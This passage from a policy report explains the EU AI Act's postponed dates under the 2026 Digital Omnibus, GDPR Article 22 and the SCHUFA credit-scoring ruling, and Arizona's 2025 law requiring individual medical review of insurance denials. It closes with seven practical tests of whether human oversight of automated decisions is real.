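The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of this. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. *Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same dates for deployers' duties.

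The rest of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency as the main new duty from that day. Organisations have to tell people about certain AI systems and mark content that AI has generated or altered.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Applies |
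| Transparency (Article 50) | Providers and deployers of certain systems | Applies, with extra time until December for marking by some existing systems |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Competent overseers, monitoring and logs (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Not postponed by name, but the practical effect is doubtful |

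The doubt in the last row comes from the wording of the delay. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. The monitoring and reporting duties are in Articles 72 and 73, which belong to Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they already apply. But these duties cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed. A manufacturer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

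If a high-risk system is already on the market when the new rules start, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Someone will have to decide whether routine model updates, like those in the German screening programme, count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A service that could previously have been at fault because its readers did not understand the software can now answer that it offered them a course.

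### When a score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older than the AI Act and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

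An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision, or by leaving the decision to another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered the second possibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

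The court checked three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the court held that this term is broad enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, as the calculation did. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so this condition was also met.

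The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would not have received the explanation that the law is meant to provide. She could not have demanded it from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything, and the bank could not have explained the score, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies. The court left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

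The court did not say how closely a bank has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, and knowing how often the bank follows the score isn't enough to decide this. Suppose two banks each follow the score in 97% of cases, but loan officers at one read every file and seldom find a reason to disagree, while those at the other never open the files. The banks' decisions differ only when a file contradicts the score, for example because it contains proof that the applicant has repaid a debt the score still counts. An investigator could collect such cases and compare what each bank did.

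The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it does not directly cover a hospital or insurer that produces its own. Under its reasoning, though, signing off decisions in batches would still be a weak defence. If an insurer in the EU copied the reported Cigna practice, Article 22 would probably be a bigger obstacle than the AI Act. The Act's Annex III entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and doesn't mention claims. Checking claims against a fixed list of tests and diagnoses may not count as AI, but it is certainly automated processing.

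### Arizona's law on insurance denials

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) applies after 30 June 2026. Before a health insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually and "exercise independent medical judgment", and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The same rule applies when the insurer directly refuses to authorise a treatment in advance.

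The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents this as a ban on using AI as the final decision-maker in denials, but the final law never mentions AI. An earlier version from the Arizona House barred insurers from using AI to deny claims. The change probably made the law stronger. An insurer could have argued that a list like PXDX is not AI, but it can't argue that 50 denials signed in ten seconds were individually reviewed.

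The law doesn't restrict approvals, so software can still pay claims at once. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and the word "solely" is open to interpretation. A medical director who looked at each file for 15 seconds and always agreed with the software might claim to have used independent judgment. To disprove that, a regulator would need records of what the director opened and for how long.

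If a proper review costs more than the claim, an insurer that obeys the law will often find it cheaper to pay, which may leave the regulator with less to do. Patients with valid claims would welcome this, but the insurer would also pay for some unneeded tests and probably pass the cost on to its customers.

### Seven tests

An organisation that promises human-centric AI should be able to show an outsider what it does differently as a result. These tests cover all three meanings, and an inspector, journalist or trade union could apply them without access to the model. The right-hand column refers to the laws discussed above. Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet.

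| Test | What to check | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | Time from opening a case to deciding it | No minimum. Arizona requires an individual review of certain denials |
| Information shown | Whether the reviewer sees the original evidence and knows the system's weak points | Article 14 covers the system's limits and how to interpret its output, but not access to the whole file |
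| Overrides without penalty | Effects of overriding on ratings, pay and paperwork | Article 14 requires the power to override. It does not mention penalties |
| A working appeal | How many people appeal, how long it takes and how often the decision changes | GDPR Article 22 requires a way to contest some automated decisions |
| A record of what was known | Inputs, output, software version, and the person's decision and reasons | Article 26 requires deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months |
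| Authority to stop the system | Who can stop it today, and when somebody last did | Articles 14 and 26 require a means of stopping and, in case of risk, suspension |
| A say for workers and those affected | Which objections led to a change | Article 26 requires information for both groups in certain cases, but gives neither a vote |

To judge whether the time per case is reasonable, the organisation can first measure how long trained reviewers need without the system. If they take four minutes to read a file and the median decision with the system takes 20 seconds, most decisions can't be based on the file. The average is not enough, because a few long reviews can hide thousands of very short ones. Planted errors are a better test of careful reading than time, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

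Penalties for overriding the system are often indirect. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. A doctor who opened files would have looked slow, whatever the rules said about independent judgment. One way to test for such a penalty is to compare what happened to employees who wrongly overrode the system with what happened to those who wrongly followed it. If only the first group had to explain themselves, overriding carries a penalty.

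An appeals process can be available but of little use. Van Terheyden, a doctor who knew how to argue his case, needed seven months and two rounds of appeal to recover $350. The share of appeals that succeed is hard to interpret by itself, because a low share may mean that the first decisions were good or that the second reviewer copies the first. An insurer could instead ask an outside doctor to review 200 denials that nobody had appealed. If the doctor would have approved 40 of them, about 20% of patients who didn't appeal had a valid claim (give or take six percentage points).

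The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is short for some uses. In the Swiss study, doctors found most interval cancers more than six months after screening. By then, a service that kept its logs only for the minimum period could not have reconstructed what the software had shown. Article 26 also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a screening service should probably keep its logs for years. The service would have to record the radiologist's reasons separately, because automatic logs don't contain them.

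To check the authority to stop the system, an inspector could ask who would switch the software off tonight, and then telephone that person.

The law is weakest in giving workers and affected people a say. Under Article 26, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers will have to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Breast screening software normally comes under Annex I instead, so that duty would not cover the women whose images it assesses.

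Consulting people involves them much more than informing them does. A screening programme could invite women and radiologists to help decide how many needless recalls are acceptable for each extra cancer found. The programme should publish their recommendations, say whether these changed the recall threshold, and explain why it rejected any of them. If years of consultation never change anything, the participants probably don't have a real say.
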